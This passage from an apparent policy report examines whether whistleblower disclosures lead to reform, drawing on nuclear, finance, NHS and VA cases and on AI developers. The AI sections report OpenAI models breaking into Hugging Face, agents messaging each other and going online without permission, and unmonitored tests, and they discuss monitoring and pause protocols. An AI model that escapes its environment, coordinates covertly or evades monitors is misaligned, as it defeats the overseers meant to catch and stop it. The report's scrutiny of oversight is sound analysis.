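Remedies at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut went much further. Engineers there had complained for years about safety and about managers who punished them for raising concerns. By 1996 all three reactors were shut down, and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission team found that the plant's management had long failed to tolerate dissent.

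In October 1996 the NRC ordered the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent, NRC-approved third party to oversee the plan. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, whose staff interviewed workers, examined how managers handled individual concerns, and reported to both the NRC and the company. The company had a strong reason to listen because it could not restart a reactor until the NRC was satisfied.

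Even so, in August 1997, managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about work on the plant's valves. The company soon concluded that the dismissals were improper and set up a board of executives to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect. The board's role resembles the review proposed above, except that its members came from inside the company.

The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never reopened. The NRC ended the oversight in March 1999, after deciding that the company now handled concerns acceptably. The improvement was probably real, but Northeast Utilities had also brought in new managers, and everyone knew that outsiders were watching, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to the consultants. The order was also not designed to compensate people whose careers had already suffered.

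No regulator has comparable power over how American AI developers treat their staff. A board could voluntarily hire such an overseer after a disputed dismissal, but executives would find it much easier to ignore the advice without the threat of a closed plant.

### Does this make whistleblowers impossible to dismiss?

Some employees who expect to be fired will probably file a report first to protect themselves from dismissal for two years, as managers may fear. The reviewer looks at what happened before the report. If a manager documented serious mistakes in March and the employee reported a safety problem in May, the company can go ahead with the dismissal. A manager who documented nothing will have more trouble dismissing the employee, which is somewhat unfair to managers who kept no record out of kindness.

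In an emergency, such as when the company suspects that someone is stealing a model, it can cut off that person's access within minutes and keep paying their salary while the reviewer looks at the evidence. Ten working days should be enough for the review in most cases.

The reviewer's workload is manageable. With ten safety reports a year and a 24-month period, the reviewer would cover about 20 whistleblowers at any time, or 120 people if each report could have come from any of six people. If the developer normally dismisses 5% of its staff each year, the reviewer would see about six dismissals a year among those 120, plus a larger number of disputed appraisals and transfers.

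Caution about retaliation will lead some managers to put off criticising a whistleblower who deserves it, and in safety work a careless person can do damage in the meantime. To limit this, the review should cover only decisions that affect pay, position or access, and leave managers free to point out mistakes.

Following the procedure also makes a justified dismissal easier to defend. In court, an outsider's approval from before the dismissal is better evidence than a memo written after the lawsuit began. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether anyone outside the company checked its decisions in October. If someone independent did, naming that person would answer some of its critics without revealing confidential information.

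## Whether reform follows: evidence from finance, healthcare and government

The invented company could protect the engineer perfectly for two years and still run the next model's tests without a monitor. AI developers have not existed long enough to show how often reform follows a disclosure. Finance, healthcare and government have a longer record, but it is hard to interpret because researchers have measured several different things and called them all reform.

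### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | Someone with authority establishes what is true | The panel finds two runs in which the model broke the rules |
| **Penalty** | A person or organisation loses money, a job or freedom | The head of testing loses a bonus |
| **Changed rule** | An organisation or legislature changes what people must do | Nobody can switch off the monitor without approval |
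| **Less harm** | The problem becomes rarer or less serious | Fewer runs go unmonitored, and fewer faults reach the public |

Any of these can happen without the others. A company can punish a manager but keep the deadline that made the manager cut corners, or it can write a rule that staff ignore. The engineer filed the report to reduce harm, but a reduction in harm is the hardest outcome to measure, so most studies measure one of the others.

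### Companies accused of fraud

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) studied American companies whose employees had accused them of financial wrongdoing. They collected 81 cases from the press and 218 from complaints to OSHA, and compared the companies with similar ones that nobody had accused. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8% in the five days around the news, and by 7.3% if the company had allegedly manipulated its earnings. The accused companies later corrected their accounts more often and faced more shareholder lawsuits.

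Companies that the press had exposed were also more likely than the comparison group to improve their governance, for example by replacing the chief executive. This counts as a change in rules at most, because a new chief executive may run a more honest company or may only reassure investors.

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, came closer to measuring harm. After a whistleblower's allegations, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than control companies did. The difference lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* gives the sample as 317 public companies whose employees complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010.

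This is good evidence, but it is a correlation. Employees may speak up when a company's accounting is at its worst, and the accounting might have improved anyway. A control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also leaves out companies that listened to their whistleblowers, because those employees had no reason to go to OSHA.

Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, is that a complaint warns managers that the SEC or another regulator may soon look closely at them. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that enforcement cases involving whistleblowers ended in higher fines and longer prison sentences for guilty executives, though this may be because whistleblowers are more common in the worst cases.

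*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) offers the closest thing to causal evidence in finance. It studied the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. Depositors suddenly moved money out of tax havens, and the market value of banks known to help tax evaders fell sharply, with the most involved banks losing the most. Banks without known ties to tax evasion lost nothing. Because the leak was sudden and those banks were unaffected, it is hard to think of another cause. But the leak worked by frightening customers and investors, and the study does not show that any bank reformed itself.

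Fear of being reported may also change companies' behaviour before anyone speaks up. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created cash awards for people who report fraud to the SEC. Some companies lobbied against the awards, arguing that they would undermine internal reporting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) notes that these companies had weaker internal compliance systems than those that didn't lobby. It describes research concluding that the programme deterred aggressive accounting, which the researchers estimated from signs such as unusually large unpaid customer bills.

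### More reports, fewer lawsuits

All of this research concerns people who went outside the company. The main study of internal reports is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They analysed a hotline provider's data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that made more use of their hotlines faced fewer major lawsuits and paid smaller settlements.

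NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, an early summary of the work, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. However, Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* quotes the researchers as acknowledging that companies with weak governance or rapid growth use their hotlines less. Good management, rather than the hotlines themselves, could therefore explain the fewer lawsuits and lower settlements.

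The study undermines the common belief that a company should aim for no hotline reports. Many executive teams told the researchers that this was their goal, but a company can achieve it by not telling staff that the hotline exists. AI developers are growing quickly, so an AI developer's board should worry if the company's hotline gets no reports.

### Wells Fargo fired the staff and kept the targets

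The American bank Wells Fargo set its employees high targets for selling extra accounts and cards. To meet them, thousands of employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, perhaps 3.5 million by the bank's later estimate.

The bank knew about the problem by 2004, when an internal investigator wrote a memo reporting that cases of staff cheating on their sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The investigator blamed the sales targets and suggested reducing or dropping them. In 2010 the bank's federal regulator noticed about 700 whistleblower complaints on the subject and asked the head of the branch network about them. The executive answered that the bank encouraged complaints and dealt with them, and the regulator did not pursue the matter further.

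The bank investigated many reports, substantiated them and dismissed the employees responsible, about 5,300 people over five years. Its hotline statistics could have looked excellent. But it kept asking whether individuals had cheated, when it would have been more useful to ask why so many did. It also dismissed some of the people who had complained. Directors learned the total number of dismissals only from the 2016 settlement with the authorities.

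On 8 September 2016, two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million against Wells Fargo. Five days later, the bank said it would end its sales targets. Its chief executive resigned in October. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance, and did not lift the limit until June 2025.

One bank's history can't show how often this happens. But the bank had kept its sales targets through 12 years of internal warnings, so it is very unlikely that it would have dropped them that week without the penalties. Ending the targets removed the main reason to invent accounts, so that kind of harm probably fell. Regulators soon found that the bank had also charged customers for car insurance they did not need, which ending the targets could not have prevented.

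### From Stafford Hospital to the guardians

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in England suffered serious neglect, and some went without water or pain relief. Helene Donnelly, an emergency department nurse, filed about 100 incident reports. In 2007 she complained that two senior nurses were making staff falsify waiting times. Managers suspended the two nurses, then let them return, and Donnelly left the next year. A regulator finally investigated the hospital, mainly because of high death rates and complaints from families.

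Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the hospital's owner, Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. The second report, in 2013, contained 290 recommendations. Parliament then required healthcare providers to be candid with injured patients, and hospitals hired thousands more nurses. A court fined the trust £200,000 over a diabetic patient who died after staff failed to give her insulin. A separate review by Francis in 2015 recommended that every trust appoint a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, and a National Guardian began work the following year.

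England therefore got findings, penalties and changed rules. It is much harder to tell whether the guardians have made patients safer, because the whole country introduced them at about the same time, leaving no comparison group.

Guardians handled about 20,000 cases in the year to March 2022 and more than 38,000 in the year to March 2025. About four in five of the people who gave feedback said they would speak up again. But in each annual NHS staff survey from 2021 to 2024, only about half of respondents said they were confident that their organisation would address a concern, with no clear trend over the period.

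That doesn't prove that the guardians failed. Confidence might have fallen after the pandemic even without them, and the survey measures what staff believe rather than what hospitals correct. Only about a fifth of guardian cases involve patient safety, so most of them would not have prevented another Stafford. Still, after a decade, the survey shows no sign that more reports lead to more action.

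The national office has now closed. Penny Dash's review of patient safety recommended moving the office's work into other organisations, which would leave the separate role of National Guardian "no longer required", as quoted by Patient Safety Learning. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) reports that the government agreed to close the office at the end of June 2026, with NHS England taking over some of its activities on 1 July. The local guardians remain, and the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 of them. The office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain* (2025) confirms that the role stays in the standard NHS contract for 2026–27.

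NHS England has also closed the public register of guardians, though each organisation must list its own guardians online. The Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, will inspect NHS trusts' arrangements. Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. It is too early to know whether it will, but the concern is reasonable because NHS England also manages the performance of the hospitals that staff complain about, and the government has announced plans to abolish NHS England too.

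Serious failures have continued since Francis's reports. In June 2026 Donna Ockenden published a review of maternity care in Nottingham. *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)* (Coates-Walker and Mills, 2026) calls it the largest maternity inquiry in NHS history. Nearly 2,500 families came forward, mostly about care between 2012 and 2025. NHS England commissioned the review only after an earlier one had lost the families' confidence.

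### The Countess of Chester Hospital

In June 2015, babies began to collapse and die unexpectedly at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Senior doctors came to suspect a nurse, Lucy Letby. The hospital moved her to office work in July 2016 but did not call the police until May 2017. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others.

Letby maintains her innocence, and dozens of scientists dispute the evidence. The Criminal Cases Review Commission is considering whether to send the case back to the Court of Appeal. Lady Justice Thirlwall, who led the public inquiry into the hospital, did not reconsider the convictions.

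In the months after the doctors raised their suspicions with executives, the hospital commissioned several reviews, none of which was a criminal investigation. A royal college examined how the unit worked. Letby then filed a grievance about being moved, the hospital upheld it, and managers told the doctors to apologise. The hospital had therefore made a finding about the doctors before anyone qualified had investigated their suspicions.

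The Thirlwall inquiry reported on 15 September 2026. Its central finding, quoted by Pilling, Barlow and Payne in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (2026), was that action to protect patients "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt". The inquiry also found that earlier action would have saved some babies. The former chief executive, Tony Chambers, denied stalling or obstructing a police investigation, but AsiaOne's *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026) reports that the inquiry found "that was precisely what he had done" for a year.

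If a court ever clears Letby, the finding that earlier action would have saved babies from attack would need rethinking, but most of the criticism of the delay would still apply. A staffing review can't settle a suspicion of murder, and a prompt, competent investigation would have helped an innocent nurse as much as it would have helped the families.

One of the Thirlwall Inquiry's 17 recommendations, set out in *Chapter 45*, is a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a colleague may be harming patients on purpose. It requires managers to act at once on any concern raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. The only exception is a concern that is obviously irrational or malicious, and managers must record why they think it is. The first step will probably be to move the suspected person away from patients while someone investigates.

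NHS England is supposed to issue the protocol by 31 March 2027. The government was still reviewing the recommendations when the report came out, although it said it had started work on cameras for babies' cots. So more than ten years after the first deaths, the case has produced detailed findings but few rule changes. Thirlwall also devoted a chapter to whether anyone had carried out the recommendations of earlier inquiries.

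Ham (2026) argues in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the inquiry report treats the hospital's board leniently. Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, notes that the directors discussed the deaths more than once and accepted the executives' plan in July 2016. One non-executive director objected that Letby might be dangerous even under supervision, but the others supported the chair. Non-executives typically work three or four days a month and depend on executives for information. The police are still investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former managers, so penalties may yet follow.

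### Waiting lists at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In late 2013 Sam Foote, a doctor at the Phoenix hospital of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told the department's inspector general that staff were hiding how long patients waited. Foote went to Congress and the press the next spring. In May 2014 the inspector general reported that 1,700 veterans were waiting for care without being on the official list. In a sample of 226 veterans, the average wait for a first appointment was 115 days, although the hospital had reported 24.

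The reaction was unusually fast. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned within days. By August Congress had passed a law that provided about $16 billion, partly to hire more staff, and let some veterans see private doctors. The department also dismissed the hospital's director, but a judge upheld the dismissal because the director had accepted gifts from a lobbyist, not because of the waiting lists.

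The problem was not new, however. The inspector general had published 18 reports on faulty scheduling since 2005. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported in 2012 that the department's waiting times were unreliable. Foote's disclosure added patients who might have died while waiting, and so made a known problem politically urgent. (The inspector general later could not establish that the delays had caused any deaths.)

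Some evidence suggests that harm fell. Penn and colleagues (2019) compared waits for new patients in 15 cities. At VA hospitals, the average fell from 22.5 days in 2014 to 17.7 in 2017, while at private practices it rose from 18.7 to 29.8. The rise at private practices makes it less likely that the VA's improvement was part of a general trend. But the VA's figures came from its own scheduling records, the kind of data its staff had falsified, and one of the researchers had run the department. Even if the figures are right, the extra money may have shortened waits more than any change in how managers treated bad news.

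In 2017 Congress passed a law that gave the Department of Veterans Affairs an Office of Accountability and Whistleblower Protection to investigate senior managers and retaliation. Two years later the inspector general found that the office had misunderstood which cases it was supposed to handle and had sent some complaints to other parts of the department without adequately protecting the whistleblowers' identities. By May 2019 the department had used the law to remove only one senior executive.

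In one case, an office created to protect whistleblowers investigated one who had complained about a senior official. The official, who was friendly with the office's head, had asked for the investigation, and the office found against the whistleblower without interviewing them. The office had a budget and was established by statute, but it reported to the secretary of the department it was investigating, and few of its early staff knew how to run an investigation.

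### How many recommendations agencies carry out

The GAO checks after four years whether agencies have carried out each of its recommendations, because they rarely act on one later than that. In recent years, agencies had carried out between 70% and 77% of recommendations by then, against a target of 80%.

There is no comparable rate for the more than 70 federal inspectors general, who mostly publish the recommendations that are still open. A House committee counted 10,894 open recommendations in 2009 and 16,906 in 2012. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many recommendations the inspectors made and how many the agencies completed. The backlog could have grown because agencies became slower or because inspectors made more recommendations.

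The GAO's figure is better than a cynic would expect, and the yearly follow-up probably helps. But the figure counts changes to rules rather than their effects. The GAO can close a recommendation once an agency has rewritten its scheduling policy, even if patients wait just as long. The figure also counts a small change to a form the same as the reorganisation of a department, though agencies presumably find small changes easier to make.

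Britain has started to follow up more openly in at least one case, the inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard of progress, which officials last updated in November 2026. A dashboard makes inaction easy to see, as long as departments don't decide for themselves what counts as finished.

### What transfers to AI developers

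The evidence is of very uneven quality:

| Field | Closest to causal | Correlation or trend | Single cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | the tax-haven leak | Bowen and colleagues; Wilde; Call and colleagues; Stubben and Welch | Wells Fargo |
| Healthcare | none | guardian cases and the staff survey | Stafford, Chester, Nottingham |
| Government | none | waiting times at VA and private practices; the GAO's rate | Phoenix and the VA's whistleblower office |

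The individual cases have the same bias as studies of known whistleblowers, because a hospital that moved a dangerous nurse within a week would never have had a public inquiry. These cases can show how internal reporting fails, but not whether it usually does.

Researchers will probably never repeat the finance studies on frontier developers, because there are too few developers. Suppose six developers have 30 serious safety incidents a year between them, and better handling of reports cuts that by 6.9%, the reduction in lawsuits that Stubben and Welch found. The expected number falls from 30 to about 28, but nobody would notice, because chance alone typically moves a count of 30 up or down by about 5.5 (its square root). Distinguishing the expected fall from chance at the usual 95% level would take about 50 years of data before the change and 50 after it. If the number of incidents halved,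 about a year on each side would be enough. A developer should therefore look for large effects on something it can count often, and be suspicious of claims of small improvements.

The deterrent effect in finance will not automatically carry over to AI developers either. The managers Wilde studied apparently became more careful because a regulator with clear rules might examine their accounts. Managers at an AI developer have less to fear from California's authorities, whose powers are unclear, and nobody yet knows how willing the European Commission will be to use its stronger powers.

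Time is a bigger obstacle. Even where reform came, it took years:

| Case | Early warning | Changed rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | internal memo, 2004 | end of sales targets, 2016 | 12 years |
| Stafford | nurse's complaint, 2007 | national guardian scheme, 2016 | 9 years |
| Chester | doctors' first concerns, 2015 | protocol due in 2027 | 12 years, if on time |
| Phoenix | GAO report, 2012 | new law, 2014 | under 2 years |

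The invented company has 24 days. If it releases a model every four months, it will have released 12 more by the time the GAO would check whether a recommendation had been carried out. Reform at this pace could help people who use later models, but not those using this one. Thirlwall's rule about acting on a suspicion before settling it is therefore at least as useful to an AI developer as to a hospital. It should also be easier for the developer to follow, because turning a monitor back on takes little effort, while a hospital that acts on a suspicion may harm an innocent nurse.

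The VA's waiting times show the risk of relying on evidence that outsiders can't check. For years the department reported short waits using figures from its own staff, until the inspector general compared them with patients' records and found they were wrong. AI developers hold nearly all the records of their tests. If a company's evidence of reform is a figure from the team that had the problem, the board should have someone outside that team recalculate it from the logs.

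Wells Fargo's mistake seems the easiest one for an AI developer to repeat. The company could discipline the head of testing for switching off the monitor and consider the matter closed, even though the next head of testing will face the same release date with the same slow monitor. A board can guard against this by asking that every substantiated report, however minor, include the reason for the misconduct, and by treating the schedule as the problem if several reports mention it.

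Without a settled safety standard, it is hard for an AI developer to show that harm has fallen. Accountants can agree that a company overstated its profits, and a wait of 115 days is plainly worse than one of 24. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, and fewer incidents after a release could reflect a safer model or just luck. The invented company can measure something narrower, the share of risky test runs in which the monitor was on. The safety committee should have an outsider check that figure in the logs for the next three models. If it stays at 100%, the company has fixed the problem the engineer reported, although it could still release a dangerous model that the monitor failed to catch.

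## What changed after disclosures at AI developers

Two OpenAI employees made nearly the same complaint as the engineer in the invented case. They emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. The two employees said no further security measures followed, according to the longer text of the article in Business Standard (2026).

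There are too few whistleblower cases at AI developers for statistical analysis. The cases are easier to compare if each account covers what the whistleblower reported and to whom, how the company responded, what changed and how soon, and whether outside pressure came before the change.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in response to the Times article that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needs to improve faster, as 杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese article *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. His statement could be true of most concerns and still not explain what happened to these two. The emails do not appear in OpenAI's account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outsiders therefore have the executives' written answer and the workers'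 statement that nothing followed, but apparently no explanation of why executives thought the existing monitoring was good enough.

It is hard to say whether acting on the emails would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its monitors did not run on the tests involved, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That supports the two employees. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so an earlier version might have missed it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on call on 27 June saw one and let the run continue.

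A month before that, in late May, an internal team had noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents going online without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the trouble in early July were unaware of the messages and their significance. But the LessWrong critique *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's technical report contains almost no reasoning from OpenAI employees, so readers can't learn why the team's observation went no further.

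Some staff had complained about security in general for much longer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, employees told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could too easily obtain details of OpenAI's technology. In August 2026, according to one source, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If this was a response to the early complaints, it came more than three and a half years later. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage, so the earlier complaints may have had effects that outsiders never heard about.

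### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI announced its main reforms on 18 and 26 August, a month before the Times article, so the article can't have caused them. The employees' emails might have contributed, but the Hugging Face breach is a more likely cause. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, according to CyberScoop, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

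A separate reason was that OpenAI concluded early in August that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. The framework committed the company to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

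OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At the end of August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI's plan of action has four parts: stronger security for its research systems, more monitoring, better training of models to stay within their instructions, and a more centralised response to incidents. The added monitoring comes closest to what the two employees wanted. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, leaving out some tests in which models could use tools. It now requires monitoring in all such tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20%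 as much computing power as the work being monitored. Monitoring a test that uses $1 million of computing would therefore add roughly $200,000, which gives a team with a deadline and a budget a reason to skip it.

The plan also changes the response to alerts. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when runs continued unless staff had a reason to stop them. The change is probably the most valuable part of the plan, but the pause still depends on people, although CyberScoop describes it as automatic. In August, OpenAI was still building the system that would stop a test if nobody answered the page.

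Outsiders will find the plan hard to check because OpenAI lists finished and unfinished work together under the heading "Changes made". For example, the list includes a new protocol that "will" clarify who can pause a run or approve its restart.

Later announcements provide some of the missing details. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which appears to be the shutdown tool the company promised in August. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the new limits on internet access and the time it takes to stop a model.

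| Reform | Position in August 2026 | Reported since |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a test | tool in development | Control Room announced on 9 November; research models stop within 35 seconds of an instruction |
| Keeping models off the internet | OpenAI was narrowing or removing access | training runs offline; work stops automatically if the monitor sees a model reach the internet |
| Written safety argument before training continues | not in the plan | OpenAI says such documents "should be required" and is writing a framework |
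| Outside assessors | OpenAI intended to involve other organisations | four organisations began work inside the company in November |

The third row comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, which describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI has therefore at least started to keep its promise to let in outside evaluators, which the three researchers it dismissed in October had urged it to do.

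Nearly everything known about these reforms comes from OpenAI. The assessors could test the most important claim fairly easily by checking whether the monitor was on in a random sample of tests.

The plan is more specific about stopping a test than about delaying a release. The new protocol covers employees who notice a model misbehaving, but the two employees who wrote the emails had noticed a gap in the company's precautions. The plan does not specify who must respond to a warning about such a gap.

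### Exit agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI moved much faster in 2024, when the problem was a contract it had been pressing departing employees to sign. The contract required them never to criticise the company or mention the agreement. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the practice back to 2017.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, left OpenAI, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. On 11 May 2024 he confirmed on LessWrong that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published an investigation on 17 May, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. By the end of the month, OpenAI had promised to drop the ban on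 criticism from its standard exit agreement and release former staff from it, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

OpenAI ended a practice of about seven years within three weeks of Kokotajlo's comment. The change was easy to make because OpenAI did not have to delay a model or repeat a test, and the clauses might not have held up in court anyway.

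AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people signed such agreements, but only five have publicly confirmed their release. Most of the others probably have no reason to announce a release. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many people it has released.

The change also spread to Anthropic, a competitor. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

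In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, and not punish staff for disclosing confidential information about risks. OpenAI had already opened an anonymous hotline in April, and it published its Raising Concerns Policy on its website in October. (AIWI also dates the policy to April, perhaps because the hotline opened then.) These changes made it easier for staff to talk about a dangerous model but did not in themselves make any model safer.

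### Microsoft's image generator and Google's ethics team

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that the OpenAI image model used in Microsoft's Copilot Designer could produce violent and sexualised images. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. In early 2024 he wrote to US senators, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Within days of the March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. OpenAI said it had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

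Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer. Microsoft never did, though it has updated some of the safety features, according to AIWI. He still worked there in March 2026, so he fared better than many whistleblowers.

Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. AIWI reports that Gebru's manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google said the paper overlooked relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Whether this was whistleblowing is debatable, because Gebru was trying to publish research rather than report wrongdoing. This report includes the case because executives had stopped an insider from warning about a risk.

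About 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting Gebru, and members of Congress wrote to Google. In February 2021, less than three months after she left, Google put its work on responsible AI under a new vice-president, Marian Croak, and promised new procedures for sensitive departures. The same week it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. There is little public evidence that the reorganisation affected which models Google released, or when.

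### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity to warn the public about AI. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but the House had only four days in session before the November election, and its leaders showed no sign of planning a broad AI law.

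By 12 September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for AI development to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). If Coxon prompted these calls, the four-day response would be the fastest of any case here. He may have had some influence, but OpenAI had already published its article on "pacing" development in August. Calling for a slowdown also demands less of a company than slowing down alone.

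Coxon warned about the whole industry and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, so the company had nothing specific to investigate or correct. No one can say when such a case would be closed. The two OpenAI employees, by contrast, had pointed to a problem that executives could have fixed and checked.

### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection adds

AIWI's *Case Studies* covers six named whistleblowers, including Kokotajlo, Jones and Gebru, and 16 cases in which anonymous insiders talked to journalists. AIWI reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an impact. A stricter test is whether the company changed what the whistleblower complained about, or something closely related.

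By that test, five of the six named cases still count, though other people sometimes deserve much of the credit. Jack Poulson resigned from Google in 2018 over a censored search engine for China, which the company later abandoned. But the press had exposed the project before he left, and many of his colleagues had protested. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, including with its driver-assistance system. Tesla later recalled two million vehicles, but the US regulator was already investigating crashes involving that system. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI describes him as still unemployed. The sixth case is Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, for which AIWI lists new laws and public scrutiny rather than a change by the company.

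Only one of the 16 entries in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* clearly shows a developer changing its practices after a disclosure. In August 2025, Reuters published Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which permitted "sensual" conversations with children. Meta revised the rules and, within weeks, its policies for teenagers. In another entry, eight people said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. OpenAI said it had made the process more efficient. AIWI records scrutiny in Congress but no return to longer tests.

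This does not show that whistleblowers should always give their names. AIWI chose well-known cases for the first group, and those companies had years to respond, while some of the anonymous reports were only weeks old when AIWI published them. Several of the anonymous reports also covered subjects with no obvious safety correction, such as delays in building data centres.

### Which changes came quickly

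| Report | To whom | Company's response | What changed | How soon | Outside pressure first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** too little monitoring of tests | executives | tests had to stay on schedule | monitoring required | months, after the incident | yes |
| **OpenAI:** weak security | leaders and the board | says it invests heavily in security | engineers moved to security | over 3½ years | yes |
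| **OpenAI:** exit agreements | the public, then the press | apology | clause dropped; former staff released | under 3 weeks | yes |
| **Microsoft:** harmful images | Microsoft and OpenAI, then the authorities | referred Jones to OpenAI | some prompts blocked | about 3 months; days after the March letters | yes |
| **Google:** risks of language models | managers, then the public | blocked Gebru's paper | new management; rules for departures | under 3 months | yes |
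| **Anthropic:** risk of human extinction | the public | chief executive called for a slowdown | no specific rule known | 4 days, for the statement | yes |
| **Meta:** chatbot rules for children | the press | confirmed the document | rules rewritten | weeks | yes |
| **OpenAI:** shorter safety tests | the press | said tests were more efficient | nothing on record | – | yes |

Companies were quickest to change contracts, published policies and product filters. One department can usually make such a change, and outsiders can see it.

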